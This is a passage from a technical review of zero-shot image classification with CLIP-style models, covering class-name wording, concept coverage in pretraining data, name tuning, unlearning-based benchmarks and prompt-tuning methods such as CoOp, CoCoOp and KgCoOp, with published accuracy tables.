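On CIFAR20 this raised accuracy from 59.6% to 65.0%. Replacing GPT-3's guesses with the dataset's true subclass names raised it to 85.3%. Across the seven datasets with known subclasses, accuracy averaged 70.0% with the plain class names, 71.7% with GPT-3's lists and 85.1% with the true subclass names. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which subclasses the images contain, which the class name alone does not provide.

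The multiplication in the third step protects against bad lists of subclasses. GPT-3 sometimes suggested poor ones, such as red, yellow and green for "apple". Average accuracy over 15 datasets was 74.49% with the multiplication and 71.61% without it, compared with 73.28% for plain class names. On four datasets, adding real subclasses that never appeared in the pictures lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.2 points.

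The method adds one query per class and requires about ten times as many text vectors. For the society, it would suit a class called "seabird" but not one called "puffin". When Novack and colleagues tested it with the true subclasses at different levels of ImageNet's hierarchy, the gain shrank from 29.65 points at the broadest level to 2.11 at the finest they tested.

### Images obtained from a name

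*SuS-X* (2022) uses each class name to build a support set of images, either with a text-to-image generator or from a large collection of captioned images, according to *Unsupervised Prototype Adapter for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). These images replace the labelled images that Tip-Adapter stores.

Building a support set of images takes the most work of the options, since someone must generate or find many images per class and encode them. It can also repeat errors in the text. If the class is the bird "crane", an image generator given only that word may draw the machine, and the resulting classifier will then match images of machines.

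Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, use a related method that takes less compute. They search about 12 million captioned images for those closest to the class name, keep the captions that mention it, and average the vectors of up to 100 of them. The final prototype is a weighted mix of 75% the ordinary vector and 25% this average. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points in tests where the list of class names grew step by step. Encoding and indexing the collection took about two hours, and each search afterwards took under five milliseconds.

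### ProText: a prompt learned from text

CuPL needs new descriptions for each new class. ProText, by Khattak and colleagues, trains a prompt on the descriptions of some classes so that it improves the prototypes of others. No images enter the training. For each class, one copy of the text encoder reads "a photo of a robin" together with trainable prompt vectors, which the method inserts in the first nine layers, and produces a vector $\tilde g_p$. A frozen copy reads a GPT-3 description of a robin and produces $\tilde g$. Training changes the prompt vectors to reduce the mean squared difference over the $d$ coordinates:

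$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\tilde g_{p,j}-\tilde g_j\right)^2$$

Training the prompt moves the vector of a short phrase towards that of a full description. The user can then put "puffin" in the phrase without having asked GPT-3 about puffins.

In the base-to-new protocol, ProText reaches 76.98% on the absent classes, against 74.22% for zero-shot CLIP. The published table also lists CuPL at 74.22%, but only because the experimenters gave it no descriptions of the absent classes and used plain CLIP for them. EuroSAT again accounts for much of the average gain. Its absent-class accuracy rose from 64.05% to 80.97%, and without it the average gain is 1.35 points instead of 2.76. On aircraft, accuracy fell by 2.16 points. Khattak and colleagues also chose the prompt length and training time for each dataset using validation data that was not used in training.

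A fairer comparison with CuPL lets both methods use descriptions of every class. ProText then averages 69.90% over the 11 datasets and CuPL 69.31%.

A third experiment shows the disadvantage of skipping the descriptions. Khattak and colleagues trained ProText on descriptions of ImageNet's classes and applied the prompt to the ten other datasets.

| Text available for the ten datasets | Average accuracy |
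|---|---|
| Names in one template | 65.15 |
| Names, with a ProText prompt trained on ImageNet descriptions | 67.23 |
| Descriptions of every class (CuPL) | 69.29 |

The transferred prompt provides about half the benefit of the descriptions. That was worthwhile when querying a language model was expensive, but a society with forty seabirds on its list can now have a language model write all forty descriptions.

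The quality of the text matters for both methods. When Khattak and colleagues trained on descriptions from Alpaca, an open model weaker than GPT-3, ImageNet accuracy was 67.10%, compared with 70.22% for GPT-3's descriptions. This was also lower than with the 80 handwritten templates. They found Alpaca's text noisy. Current language models write far better descriptions than GPT-3 did, but it is unclear how much of the improvement an old text encoder can use.

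### Learned names

If the society has photographs of some classes, it can use them to adjust those classes' names and leave the others unchanged. Parisot, Yang and McDonagh (2023), in *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, keep both encoders and the template frozen. For each adapted class, they replace the name's word vectors with one trainable vector, which starts as the average of the originals, and train it on 16 labelled images. If the society has photographs of robins but not puffins, the phrase for robins becomes "a photo of a" followed by the learned vector, and the phrase for puffins stays the same.

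| Test images and list of names | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | Learned names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted classes | 69.4 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Absent classes | 74.2 | 64.1 | 74.2 |
| All classes on one list | 65.2 | 65.7 | 68.7 |

These are averages over the 11 datasets. The gain on adapted classes equals that of CoOp, whose shared context changes every prototype. Absent-class accuracy stays at 74.2% by construction, because no trained number enters the prototypes of absent classes or the image vectors. The figure depends on the template, and falls to 73.1% when "a photo of a" is used for every dataset in place of templates engineered for some of them. Only restricted accuracy is guaranteed not to change. On a joint list, photographs of puffins can still be misclassified as robins, because the robin prototype has been relearned.

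The society can also use the method to add classes later. Parisot and colleagues trained names for the first half of the classes and then for the second half, without returning to the first half's images, and reached 76.3% on all classes. CoOp reached 71.7% in the same sequence, because its second round of training changed the context used for the first half. With only one or two images per class, however, learned names do worse than prompt learning.

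### Names that mislead the encoder

Learned names also show what was wrong with the old ones. Parisot and colleagues applied their method to an object detector built on CLIP and looked for the ordinary words closest to each learned name. A class labelled "arctic" had moved towards "boot". The label means a kind of overshoe, which the text encoder could not determine from the name alone. "Trousers" had moved towards "pants" and "postbox" towards "mailbox", presumably because American English dominates the pretraining captions. "Tricycle" had moved close to "rickshaw", but the labels may have been wrong, since the pictures looked more like rickshaws and carts. Once someone has noticed such a problem, they can correct it without training by typing a better name, such as "mailbox" instead of "postbox".

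Adding a category to the prompt can help when class names are ambiguous. "Boxer" and "sphynx" are breeds in a dataset of pets but mean something else in most other captions. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, adding "breed" raised accuracy on the pets from 85.06% to 86.73%, while the unsuitable category "place" lowered it to 79.91%. However, an unrelated category can also improve accuracy. On the 200 bird species, the plain template scored 51.28%, compared with 52.23% when "bird" was added and 52.62% when "land use" was added.

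Technical names, by contrast, fail because they seldom appeared with images in the encoder's pretraining data. Dong and colleagues cite work in which common English names for species gave better accuracy than scientific ones, so "Atlantic puffin" is a safer choice than "*Fratercula arctica*". They also describe a method that uses a language model to replace rare terms with more frequent synonyms. Neither remedy helps with a name that never occurred in pretraining and has no common synonym.

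Aircraft variants are hard to classify from their names alone. The labels in the FGVC Aircraft dataset include codes such as "737-700" and "737-800", which refer to aeroplanes that differ mainly in length. The codes don't describe appearance, and the common name, "Boeing 737", fits both. In the comparison by Khattak and colleagues, one template gets 24.90% on this dataset, and methods that use more text still score below 30%, with CuPL at 27.66% and ProText at 29.01%.

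### Longer lists

Adding a name to the list can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as with the two waxwings. Ren and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They first tested each group with only its own five names on the list. They then merged the groups one at a time in random orders, adding each group's names and images, and averaged the accuracy over all the steps.

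| CLIP model | Five names | Average while the list grows to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (an older type of image encoder) | 68.3 | 55.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.0 | 69.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 72.6 |

The right-hand column understates the loss at 100 names because it includes the early steps, when the list is still short. On images of insects alone, ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 81.2% with five names to 57.0% with all 100.

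Adding class names causes errors because the right name typically leads its closest rival by only a small margin. For each image, Ren and colleagues subtracted the highest similarity to a wrong name from the similarity to the right one, and the median difference was 0.005. Multiplied by 100, that is half a logit, which makes the right class only about 1.6 times as probable as its closest rival. A new name therefore needs to be only slightly more similar to the image than that rival to be chosen instead. Averaging over templates hardly helps. It raised the growing-list figure by 0.7 points for ViT-B/32 and did not change it for ViT-B/16.

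Accuracy depends more on which class names are added than on how many. When other groups' names were added, accuracy fell by 0.53 points on the flower group and by 21.08 on medium-sized mammals. Ren and colleagues also merged whole datasets. Adding the names of pets and cars to those of flowers, in any order, barely lowered accuracy on the images already there. Merging CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 31.4 points, largely because their class names overlap in meaning. For example, one list has "cat" and another has "tiger cat", which describe the same animal.

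When Ren and colleagues searched a dictionary for the most harmful additions to CIFAR10's ten classes, they found that adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered accuracy by 52.7 points. Equidae is the horse family, so the label is true of a picture of a horse, but the dataset counts it as an error. The society will have the same problem if its list contains both "gull" and "herring gull", or both "guillemot" and "common murre", the British and American names for one species. It should merge such entries, or count either answer as correct, before attributing the errors to the encoder.

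## Checking whether the model learned the class in pretraining

Better wording helps only if the text encoder has already learned to connect some form of the class name with pictures. It has surely done so for puffins, but a recently described species or a regional dish may never have appeared in the pretraining captions. CLIP learned most of the standard protocol's absent classes in pretraining, so success on them may be partly recall.

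### How often the concept appeared

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Udandarao and colleagues, compares how often a concept occurs in the pretraining data with how well models handle it zero-shot. For CLIP models the measures were classification accuracy and text-to-image retrieval, where a search succeeds if the right picture is among the top ten. All 16 plots showed a log-linear relation. If $n$ is the number of occurrences, then roughly

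$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} n$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds about the same number of points, $b$. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, but takes ten times as many new examples.

Frequent concepts might score well because their test images look more like the pretraining images, but the relation persisted when the researchers controlled for that similarity, and also when they pretrained on entirely synthetic data. Each point in the plots is an average over concepts with similar counts, so the relation is more reliable for a long list of classes than for any single one. It also can't be applied to a class that never occurred, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

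*Concept-pedia* (Ghonim, Bejgu et al., 2025) tested newer models on a much wider range of concepts. Its benchmark, Concept-10k, has 9,837 concepts from Wikipedia captions, each with five images that linguists checked by hand. The best model, SigLIP-SO400M, scored 83.2% on ImageNet but 40.3% on Concept-10k. A mid-sized CLIP model fell from 68.3% to 22.0%.

Poor coverage in pretraining is only one possible cause of this drop. Concept-10k has almost ten times as many names as ImageNet, and a longer list lowers accuracy by itself. Some concepts are also hard to show in a picture. SigLIP-SO400M reached 69.2% on animals but only 23.2% on psychological concepts, a category that includes "necessity". Ghonim and colleagues ruled out the possibility that Wikipedia's images are much harder. SigLIP-large scored 83.0% on new images of ImageNet's concepts, compared with 87.6% on images from ImageNet. They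 didn't compare lists of equal length or count pretraining captions, so the size of the coverage effect is unknown.

Their fine-tuning experiments give better evidence that coverage matters. Training SigLIP-large on other Wikipedia images raised its Concept-10k accuracy from 36.1% to 41.9%. Training it on ImageNet-21k, whose roughly 22,000 categories are mostly objects and plants, lowered its accuracy to 32.6%.

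### Classes whose names never occurred

To study a count of zero, Chen and colleagues built LAION-Beyond, a benchmark for OpenCLIP models. It has 674 out-of-pretraining classes and 324 covered ones, in nine domains. They screened names against the words and phrases in LAION-400M, the captioned images used to pretrain one version of OpenCLIP:

1. For animals, insects and plants, they took species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and checked both the scientific and the common name.
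2. For food, clothing, folk art, landmarks and architecture, they had GPT-4 suggest classes related to the covered ones, and kept those whose names were missing from the captions. They checked these names in the original language and in English.
3. For Pokémon, they took the official list of characters and kept the names that never appeared.

They compared everything in lower case because the text encoder also lowercases its input. People then checked that the images collected from the web showed the right class.

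The screening applies only to names, so a photograph of a fox-coloured stingless bee may still be in the pretraining data with a caption such as "bee on a yellow flower". LAION-Beyond therefore tests classes whose names are absent from the pretraining data, though pictures of them may be present.

Chen and colleagues first tested whether the image encoder could tell the classes apart without names, by clustering the image vectors and measuring how well the clusters matched the true classes. They then measured ordinary zero-shot accuracy, with a separate list of names for each group of classes.

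| Domain | Clustering, covered | Clustering, out-of-pretraining | Zero-shot, covered | Zero-shot, out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 40.27 | 37.27 | 41.66 | 19.70 |
| Architecture | 91.04 | 81.06 | 48.60 | 22.49 |
| Clothing | 82.09 | 68.92 | 64.57 | 16.18 |
| Folk art | 78.02 | 76.60 | 49.67 | 27.07 |
| Food | 81.72 | 80.65 | 56.93 | 8.88 |
| Insects and spiders | 50.44 | 48.30 | 33.28 | 16.86 |
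| Landmarks | 93.01 | 86.39 | 93.41 | 25.65 |
| Plants and fungi | 55.71 | 53.17 | 33.71 | 15.71 |
| Pokémon | 34.07 | 35.80 | 58.58 | 15.47 |
| Published average | 68.15 | 63.13 | 53.38 | 18.67 |

Clustering is about five points worse for the out-of-pretraining classes, and zero-shot accuracy is almost 35 points worse. (The nine clustering figures for covered classes actually average 67.37, which makes the clustering gap 4.24.) The contrast is sharpest for food, where pictures of out-of-pretraining dishes cluster almost as well as those of covered dishes, but the model picks the right name for them less than 9% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the image encoder separates the classes but the text encoder does not place their names near the right pictures.

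Few-shot training results support this. A linear probe, which trains a classifier on image vectors and ignores the text encoder, came close to the best method in four of the nine domains. The image vectors in those domains must therefore have contained the necessary information.

The size of the zero-shot gap is less certain. The out-of-pretraining group has about twice as many classes, so its lists of names are longer. Chen and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of the classes, which would turn the averages of 53.38 and 18.67 into 17.3 and 12.6. But this doesn't undo the effect of the longer lists. Testing both groups on lists of equal length would be a better control.

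Language may also contribute to the gap. Some of the missing names are in Japanese, Korean or Cyrillic script, which a text encoder trained mainly on English captions may encode poorly regardless of the class. The average gap is 18.8 points for animals, insects and plants, which have common names in English, and 42.6 points for the five domains with names in many languages. Script cannot fully explain the gap, since it is 43.1 points for Pokémon, whose names are the official English ones.

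There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that images will always separate so well. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses contrastive training with captions that omit or misstate something in the picture. It proves that, under idealised conditions, the learned vectors depend only on the properties that captions report reliably. If captions never distinguished two frogs by their markings, an ideal model would discard the markings. Real captions are varied and real training falls short of that ideal, so OpenCLIP keeps more than the theorem would suggest. But a class is unlikely to cluster well if it differs from its relatives only in a detail that captions don't mention.

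### The reversed gap on LAION-5B

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with models pretrained on the larger LAION-2B and LAION-5B, each time keeping only the names that were also missing from the larger set. With LAION-2B, the two groups of classes scored about the same before adjustment. With LAION-5B, the out-of-pretraining classes scored higher than the covered ones both before and after adjustment.

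They take this as further evidence that more data does not reliably cure the misalignment, which is odd because the unnamed classes did better. A change in the set of classes is a more likely explanation. The LAION-5B results by domain cover only animals, insects, plants and Pokémon, and leave out landmarks and clothing, where the original gaps were largest. Fewer names also survived the stricter screening, and shorter lists are easier. On plants, for example, out-of-pretraining accuracy was 15.7% in the LAION-400M test and 34.3% in the LAION-5B test, but the second test may have used an easier list as well as a better model. Running the LAION-400M model on the LAION-5B list would separate the two effects.

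A class name can be informative even if the full name never appeared in pretraining. "Orange-breasted Bunting" is on the out-of-pretraining list for LAION-400M, but the pretraining data certainly contains "orange", "breasted" and "bunting", which together describe the bird. "Hangehange", a plant on the same list, has no familiar words in its name to describe it. A count of zero for the full name therefore means something different for the two classes.

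Models that contain a language model may be able to use wider knowledge of this kind. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) removed category names such as "bird" from image training, and the models still recognised the categories above chance, even with every such name removed. With a randomly initialised language model, accuracy fell close to chance, so the knowledge came from text. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) also reports results well above chance on labels absent from the training that connects images to language, even with a language model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

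Accuracy above chance can still be far too low to be useful. The joined models in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* failed even on simple ImageNet classes without synonyms when those classes were held out of image-text training. A broad category is probably easier to infer than a specific one, because a model that has seen images of robins paired with the word "robin" can learn from text that robins are birds.

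### Tuning the name

If the image vectors are good and the name is the problem, the efficient fix is to change what the text encoder receives for that name. Name-tuning trains only the word vectors of the missing names and freezes both encoders, similar to how Parisot and colleagues learn names. Chen and colleagues developed one version for labelled images and another for unlabelled ones.

The few-shot version initializes each class name with vectors from BERT, an older language model. A name made of familiar words gets new tokens, so training does not change how the model handles those words elsewhere. Another model wrote a caption for each training image, and people checked it. The method swaps captions among similar classes. A garment's name, for example, may move from "a woman in a …" to "people are dressed in …", but never to a caption about animals. In a test on animals, training the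 names without swapping helped only slightly, so much of the gain comes from the extra captions that swapping provides.

The table gives average accuracy over the nine domains after training on four labelled images per out-of-pretraining class. In the last column, the model chose from covered and out-of-pretraining names together.

| Method | Out-of-pretraining classes | Covered classes | Both on one list |
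|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 18.67 | 53.38 | 24.70 |
| CoOp | 58.34 | 38.24 | 40.80 |
| CoCoOp | 27.84 | 40.93 | 23.88 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 68.69 | 46.73 | 53.20 |
| Name-tuning | 77.74 | 53.38 | 60.72 |

In this experiment, the model is adapted to classes missing from pretraining, while the classes covered in pretraining are absent from the adaptation data. As with learned names, accuracy on the covered classes does not change, whereas CoOp loses 15 points on them. Larger models still needed tuning. When Chen and colleagues tested six CLIP models of different sizes on Pokémon, zero-shot accuracy barely improved with size, while name-tuning greatly increased accuracy for each model.

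They also prove that prompts and adapters can fail on missing names. If the untrained word vector of a new name lies very close to that of a known class, the text encoder gives both names almost the same prototype, and no shared prompt will move them far apart. The proof is correct for that case, but it shows only that such a collision is possible. In the experiment, CoOp and CLIP-Adapter both improved greatly on zero-shot accuracy without changing the names.

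The second version, which Chen and colleagues call zero-shot name learning, needs no labels for the new classes. It does need 16 unlabelled images of each, plus labelled images of covered classes:

1. Train a small layer on top of the frozen image encoder to group the images, using the labelled covered classes as a guide to how fine the groups should be.
2. Average the vectors in each group to find its centre.
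3. Assign one name to each group so that the total similarity between names and centres is as high as possible.
4. Treat the most confident images as labelled, and tune the names on them.

The third step can correct errors that zero-shot classification makes. Suppose the pictures of two unknown seabirds are all slightly closer to the first name than to the second. Zero-shot classification gives every picture the first name, but a one-to-one assignment has to give one bird's pictures the second name.

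Average accuracy over the nine domains rose from 18.7% to 35.0%, but most of the gain came from a few of them. Accuracy on Pokémon rose from 15.5% to 62.7%, while accuracy on folk art rose by only half a percentage point and finished below that of TransCLIP, a competing method. The procedure also assumes that every name on the list occurs in the pictures. If the society's unsorted photographs include no guillemots, the method will still label some group "guillemot".

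### Removing classes from a trained model

Nobody outside OpenAI can search the captions used to train the original CLIP. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) instead make a trained CLIP model forget a dataset's classes, then test how well few-shot methods can teach it those classes again.

Their unlearning step compares how important each weight is for the classes to forget and for other data to retain. The measure of importance is Fisher information, which is large when small changes in the weight strongly affect the loss. Let $F_f$ and $F_r$ be a weight's importance on the two sets. If $F_f>\alpha F_r$, the method shrinks the weight:

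$$\theta\;\rightarrow\;\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_r}{F_f},\,1\right)\theta$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how selective the step is, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it shrinks the weights. A weight that matters almost only to the forgotten classes ends up near zero. Kravets and colleagues did this for seven datasets, one at a time. Accuracy on five other datasets not used in the unlearning fell by less than three points on average.

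They then ran 13 existing methods and one of their own with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class. With three random seeds and four strengths of unlearning, that made 5,880 experiments. At the mildest strength, CoOp's average accuracy was 15.3%, compared with 71.4% for the original model. PromptSRC fell from 74.7% to 20.1%. Their own method, SEPRES, fell only from 75.4% to 56.4%. It combines prompts inside both encoders with a trainable vector added to each class's text prototype, so the prototype can move away from the text encoder's representation of the class name.

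The test supplies labelled images of every class it scores, so it measures how well a method can learn a class. It doesn't directly measure performance on classes absent from the adaptation data. Its validity depends on whether the model that has unlearned the classes resembles one that never saw them.

Zero-shot accuracy after unlearning is 3.5%, above the roughly 0.8% expected from guessing. The published tables give it as a fraction, 0.035, beside other results in percent. It must be a fraction because CLIP-Adapter, which changes the model little when it has one image per class, scores 3.7% on the same datasets. For Caltech101 alone, the tables list 0.080 with no images and 8.0 for CLIP-Adapter with one. One objection is that the model must know the classes because it avoids the right answers, but this depends on misreading 0.035 as a percentage, which would put accuracy well below chance.

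To check this directly, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out dogs, birds or vehicles. They compared these with a model trained on all the classes and then made to unlearn the omitted ones. The table averages the results over the three groups.

| Accuracy on the removed classes | Never trained on them | Trained, then unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 7.1 | 4.7 |
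| 13 existing methods, average over 1 to 16 images | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| SEPRES, average over 1 to 16 images | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| SEPRES, 16 images | 24.0 | 41.8 |

They conclude that the two conditions are similar. The existing methods do score similarly in both, but so low that a difference could hardly show. SEPRES, the one method that learned much, did far better on unlearned classes than on classes the model had never seen, which suggests that the unlearned model still held useful information about the classes it had unlearned. Some of the difference may have another cause, since the models that never saw the classes were also somewhat weaker on everything else (48% to 53%, against 55% or 56%).

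The detailed results support the same conclusion. On Caltech101 with 16 images per class, six methods that train different parts of the model all finished between 17.3% and 18.2%. The two methods that add a free vector to each class's prototype, SEPRES and TaskRes, reached 94.8% and 59.8%. One would expect the other six to share a ceiling if unlearning had left many names with nearly identical text vectors while the image vectors stayed usable. TaskRes even improved, from 9.4% to 12.6% on average, when stronger unlearning removed more of the model's general knowledge, which would be strange if missing knowledge were limiting it.

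Unlearning therefore seems to damage the link from names to pictures more than it erases what the image encoder learned. LAION-Beyond shows a similar but much milder pattern in classes that really were unnamed in pretraining. With four images per class, CoOp reached 58.3% on LAION-Beyond and only 15.7% after unlearning, though the comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ. LAION-Beyond is probably the better guide to how a large model handles a class that its captions never named. The from-scratch models are closer to the rarer case in which pretraining lacked the pictures too. In the from-scratch models, the image vectors of the excluded birds overlapped more with one another and with other classes than they did in the fully trained model.

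### Checking one's own classes

If the pretraining captions are public, as they are for OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, the society should begin by searching them:

1. Convert the captions and names to lower case, and search for the common name, the scientific name, synonyms and foreign names.
2. Open a sample of the matching images. A thousand hits for "crane" may be mostly machinery.
3. If one form of the name is much more frequent than the others, use it in the prompt.
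4. If no form occurs, look at the words within the name. A descriptive name may still work, and an opaque one probably won't.

When a model's pretraining captions are private, a small test can show whether the problem lies in how it represents the images or in how it matches them to names. In an invented example, the society has ten photographs of each of eight seabirds from a remote island. For comparison, it collects ten photographs of each of eight familiar garden birds. It sorts each set's image vectors into eight groups with a standard clustering algorithm, matches the groups to the species, and counts the photographs in the right group. It then classifies the same photographs by name, using only the eight names in each set so that the lists are equally long.

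| Birds | Correct by clustering | Correct by name |
|---|---|---|
| Garden birds | 78% | 85% |
| Island seabirds | 74% | 30% |

With 80 photographs in each set, these percentages are uncertain by about five points either way, but the drop from 85% to 30% is far larger. The image encoder separates the seabirds about as well as the garden birds, so it doesn't need further training, which could make it less accurate on other birds. The society should first try other names and then tune the names on labelled photographs.

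If the seabirds had also clustered poorly, the image encoder might be unable to tell them apart. But clustering can fail simply because the pictures of each class vary in style. Pokémon, for example, appear on cards, as figurines and in screenshots. The out-of-pretraining ones clustered at only 35.8%, yet name-tuning with four images of each reached 77.9%. Before retraining the encoder, the society should therefore train a linear probe on some of the labelled photographs and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the names are still the part to repair.

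## Adapting on some classes without losing accuracy among the others

If CLIP can already recognise the society's seabirds by name, training it on garden birds could reduce its accuracy on those seabirds. Most experiments measure that loss with restricted accuracy, where a model shown a puffin chooses only among seabirds.

### One prompt shared by every class

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the shared context $P$ that CoOp trains has four vectors of 512 numbers each and starts as the words "a photo of a". Let $w_k(P)$ be the prototype of class $k$ with this context, and $v_i$ the vector of training image $i$. With $A$ for the set of adapted classes, training minimises the cross-entropy

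$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(P)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot w_{y_i}(P)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in A}\exp(v_i\cdot w_k(P)/\tau)}$$

No absent class appears in this formula, but training moves the absent prototypes anyway. Let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of $w_k$ with respect to $P$, $p_{ik}$ the probability that the model gives class $k$ for image $i$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of gradient descent changes the context by

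$$\Delta P=-\frac{\eta}{n\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k\in A}\big(p_{ik}-\mathbf 1[y_i=k]\big)\,J_k^{\top}v_i$$

and the prototype of an absent class $a$ then moves by about $J_a\,\Delta P$. The garden birds determine $\Delta P$, and no term in the loss grows if the puffin's prototype ends up closer to pictures of guillemots. A small shift can be enough, since the right name typically leads its closest rival by a cosine similarity of only about 0.005, as Ren and colleagues found.

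On average over the 11 datasets of the base-to-new protocol, CoOp is 13.35 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the adapted classes and 11.00 points less accurate on the absent ones, so the two have about the same harmonic mean. CoOp's accuracy on absent classes is lower on all 11 datasets, with the largest drop, 21.45 points, on the human actions of UCF101. On photographs of food, its accuracy is lower on the adapted classes too.

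Adding labelled images of the adapted classes doesn't improve accuracy on the absent ones. *Generalizable Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) compares CoOp with 4 and with 16 images per class. Accuracy on adapted classes rose from 72.06% to 77.24%, while accuracy on absent classes fell from 59.69% to 57.40%. Zero-shot CLIP scored 69.02% on the absent classes in the same comparison.

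Under the protocol, the society can avoid this loss simply by using the trained context for garden birds and the original template for seabirds. This works because CoOp leaves the image encoder frozen and each test image's group is known. Combining CoOp's 82.69% on adapted classes with CLIP's 74.22% on absent ones gives a harmonic mean of 78.23, higher than CoCoOp's 75.83. A remedy for CoOp is useful only if it beats 74.22% on the absent classes, or if the user needs a single set of prototypes for all the names.

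### Making the context depend on the image

CoCoOp adds an offset to each context vector, computed from the image being classified:

$$P_m(v)=P_m+h(v),\qquad m=1,\dots,M$$

Here $h$ is a small two-layer network, trained together with the context. Zhou and colleagues argue that a fixed context is optimised for one set of classes, while a context that describes each image is less tied to that set. CoCoOp recovers most of the accuracy that CoOp lost on absent classes, but is 2.22 points less accurate on adapted ones.

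CoCoOp's gain over CoOp on absent classes doesn't seem to come from its extra parameters. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues trained a CoOp with 60 context vectors, which has nearly as many parameters as CoCoOp. It scored 65.34% on absent classes, compared with 67.88% for the ordinary CoOp and 70.43% for CoCoOp.

CoCoOp takes a lot of computation because every image needs its own pass of all the class names through the text encoder, so Zhou and colleagues had to train with one image per batch. Nothing in its loss keeps the prototypes near the positions that worked before adaptation, either. On aircraft variants, it scored 23.71% on absent classes, hardly better than CoOp and 12.58 percentage points below zero-shot CLIP.

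### Holding the model near its starting point

KgCoOp goes back to a fixed context and adds a penalty for moving the prototypes. If $w_k^0$ is the original prototype of class $k$ and there are $C$ adapted classes, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(P)=1-\frac1C\sum_{k\in A}\cos\big(w_k(P),\,w_k^0\big)$$

and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\mathcal{R}$. Zhang writes the penalty as the mean squared distance between the two prototypes. For vectors of length one, that equals $2\mathcal{R}$, so a weight of 8 on the cosine form corresponds to 4 on the squared distance. It is worth checking which form a piece of code uses before copying its $\lambda$.

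The penalty applies only to the adapted names. It protects puffins indirectly, because a context that barely moves dozens of known prototypes probably won't move the others far. If the society already has its seabird list, it can compute the cosine between each seabird's old and new prototypes without any photographs. A low cosine is a warning, although it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

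KgCoOp reaches 73.60% accuracy on absent classes, 10.38 points above CoOp, and 80.73% on adapted classes, 1.96 points below CoOp. A related penalty also helps when some adapted classes have far fewer images than others. In *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of images per class so that the rarest class had 6% as many as the most common. Adding their version of the penalty to the rest of their method raised the average harmonic mean from 71.85 to 72.47.

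PromptSRC puts trained vectors into both encoders, so the image vectors move as well and holding the prototypes is no longer enough. It therefore also keeps the image features and the predictions close to those of the frozen model. Two related methods show what such terms look like. CoPrompt, which Roy and Etemad (2023) introduce in *Consistency-Guided Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, compares features. ProGrad, as Zhang describes it, compares the trained model's probabilities $p_k$ with the zero-shot ones, $p_k^0$:

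$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}=2-\cos(w_y,w_y^0)-\cos(v,v^0),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{predictions}}=\sum_{k\in A}p_k^0\log\frac{p_k^0}{p_k}$$

PromptSRC uses a different distance measure for the features. CoPrompt also gives the frozen text encoder a language model's description of the class instead of the template, and gives the frozen image encoder an altered copy of the image.

A model trained to copy zero-shot CLIP's predictions also copies its mistakes, a problem that copying features avoids. Zero-shot CLIP has only 72% accuracy on the flower classes used for adaptation. When Marouf and colleagues trained a single prompt with an added loss term for copying predictions, accuracy on those classes fell from 94.21% to 87.46%, while accuracy on the flower classes absent from adaptation rose by only 0.71 points.

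### How often adaptation beats zero-shot CLIP

The table gives each method's accuracy on absent classes minus that of zero-shot CLIP, in points, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | CoOp | CoCoOp | KgCoOp | PromptSRC | CoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.26 | +2.29 | +1.82 | +2.59 | +3.13 |
| Caltech101 | −4.19 | −0.19 | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.90 |
| OxfordPets | −1.97 | +0.43 | +0.50 | +0.04 | +0.84 |
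| StanfordCars | −14.49 | −1.30 | +0.15 | +0.08 | −0.49 |
| Flowers102 | −18.13 | −6.05 | −3.07 | −1.30 | −1.20 |
| Food101 | −8.96 | +0.07 | +0.48 | +0.31 | +0.85 |
| FGVCAircraft | −13.99 | −12.58 | −2.74 | +1.58 | +3.04 |
| SUN397 | −9.46 | +1.51 | +1.18 | +3.12 | +4.68 |
| DTD | −18.72 | −3.90 | −4.91 | +3.07 | +4.83 |
| EuroSAT | −9.31 | −4.01 | +0.29 | +9.85 | +14.52 |
| UCF101 | −21.45 | −4.05 | −0.83 | +1.30 | +2.07 |
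| Datasets above CLIP | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

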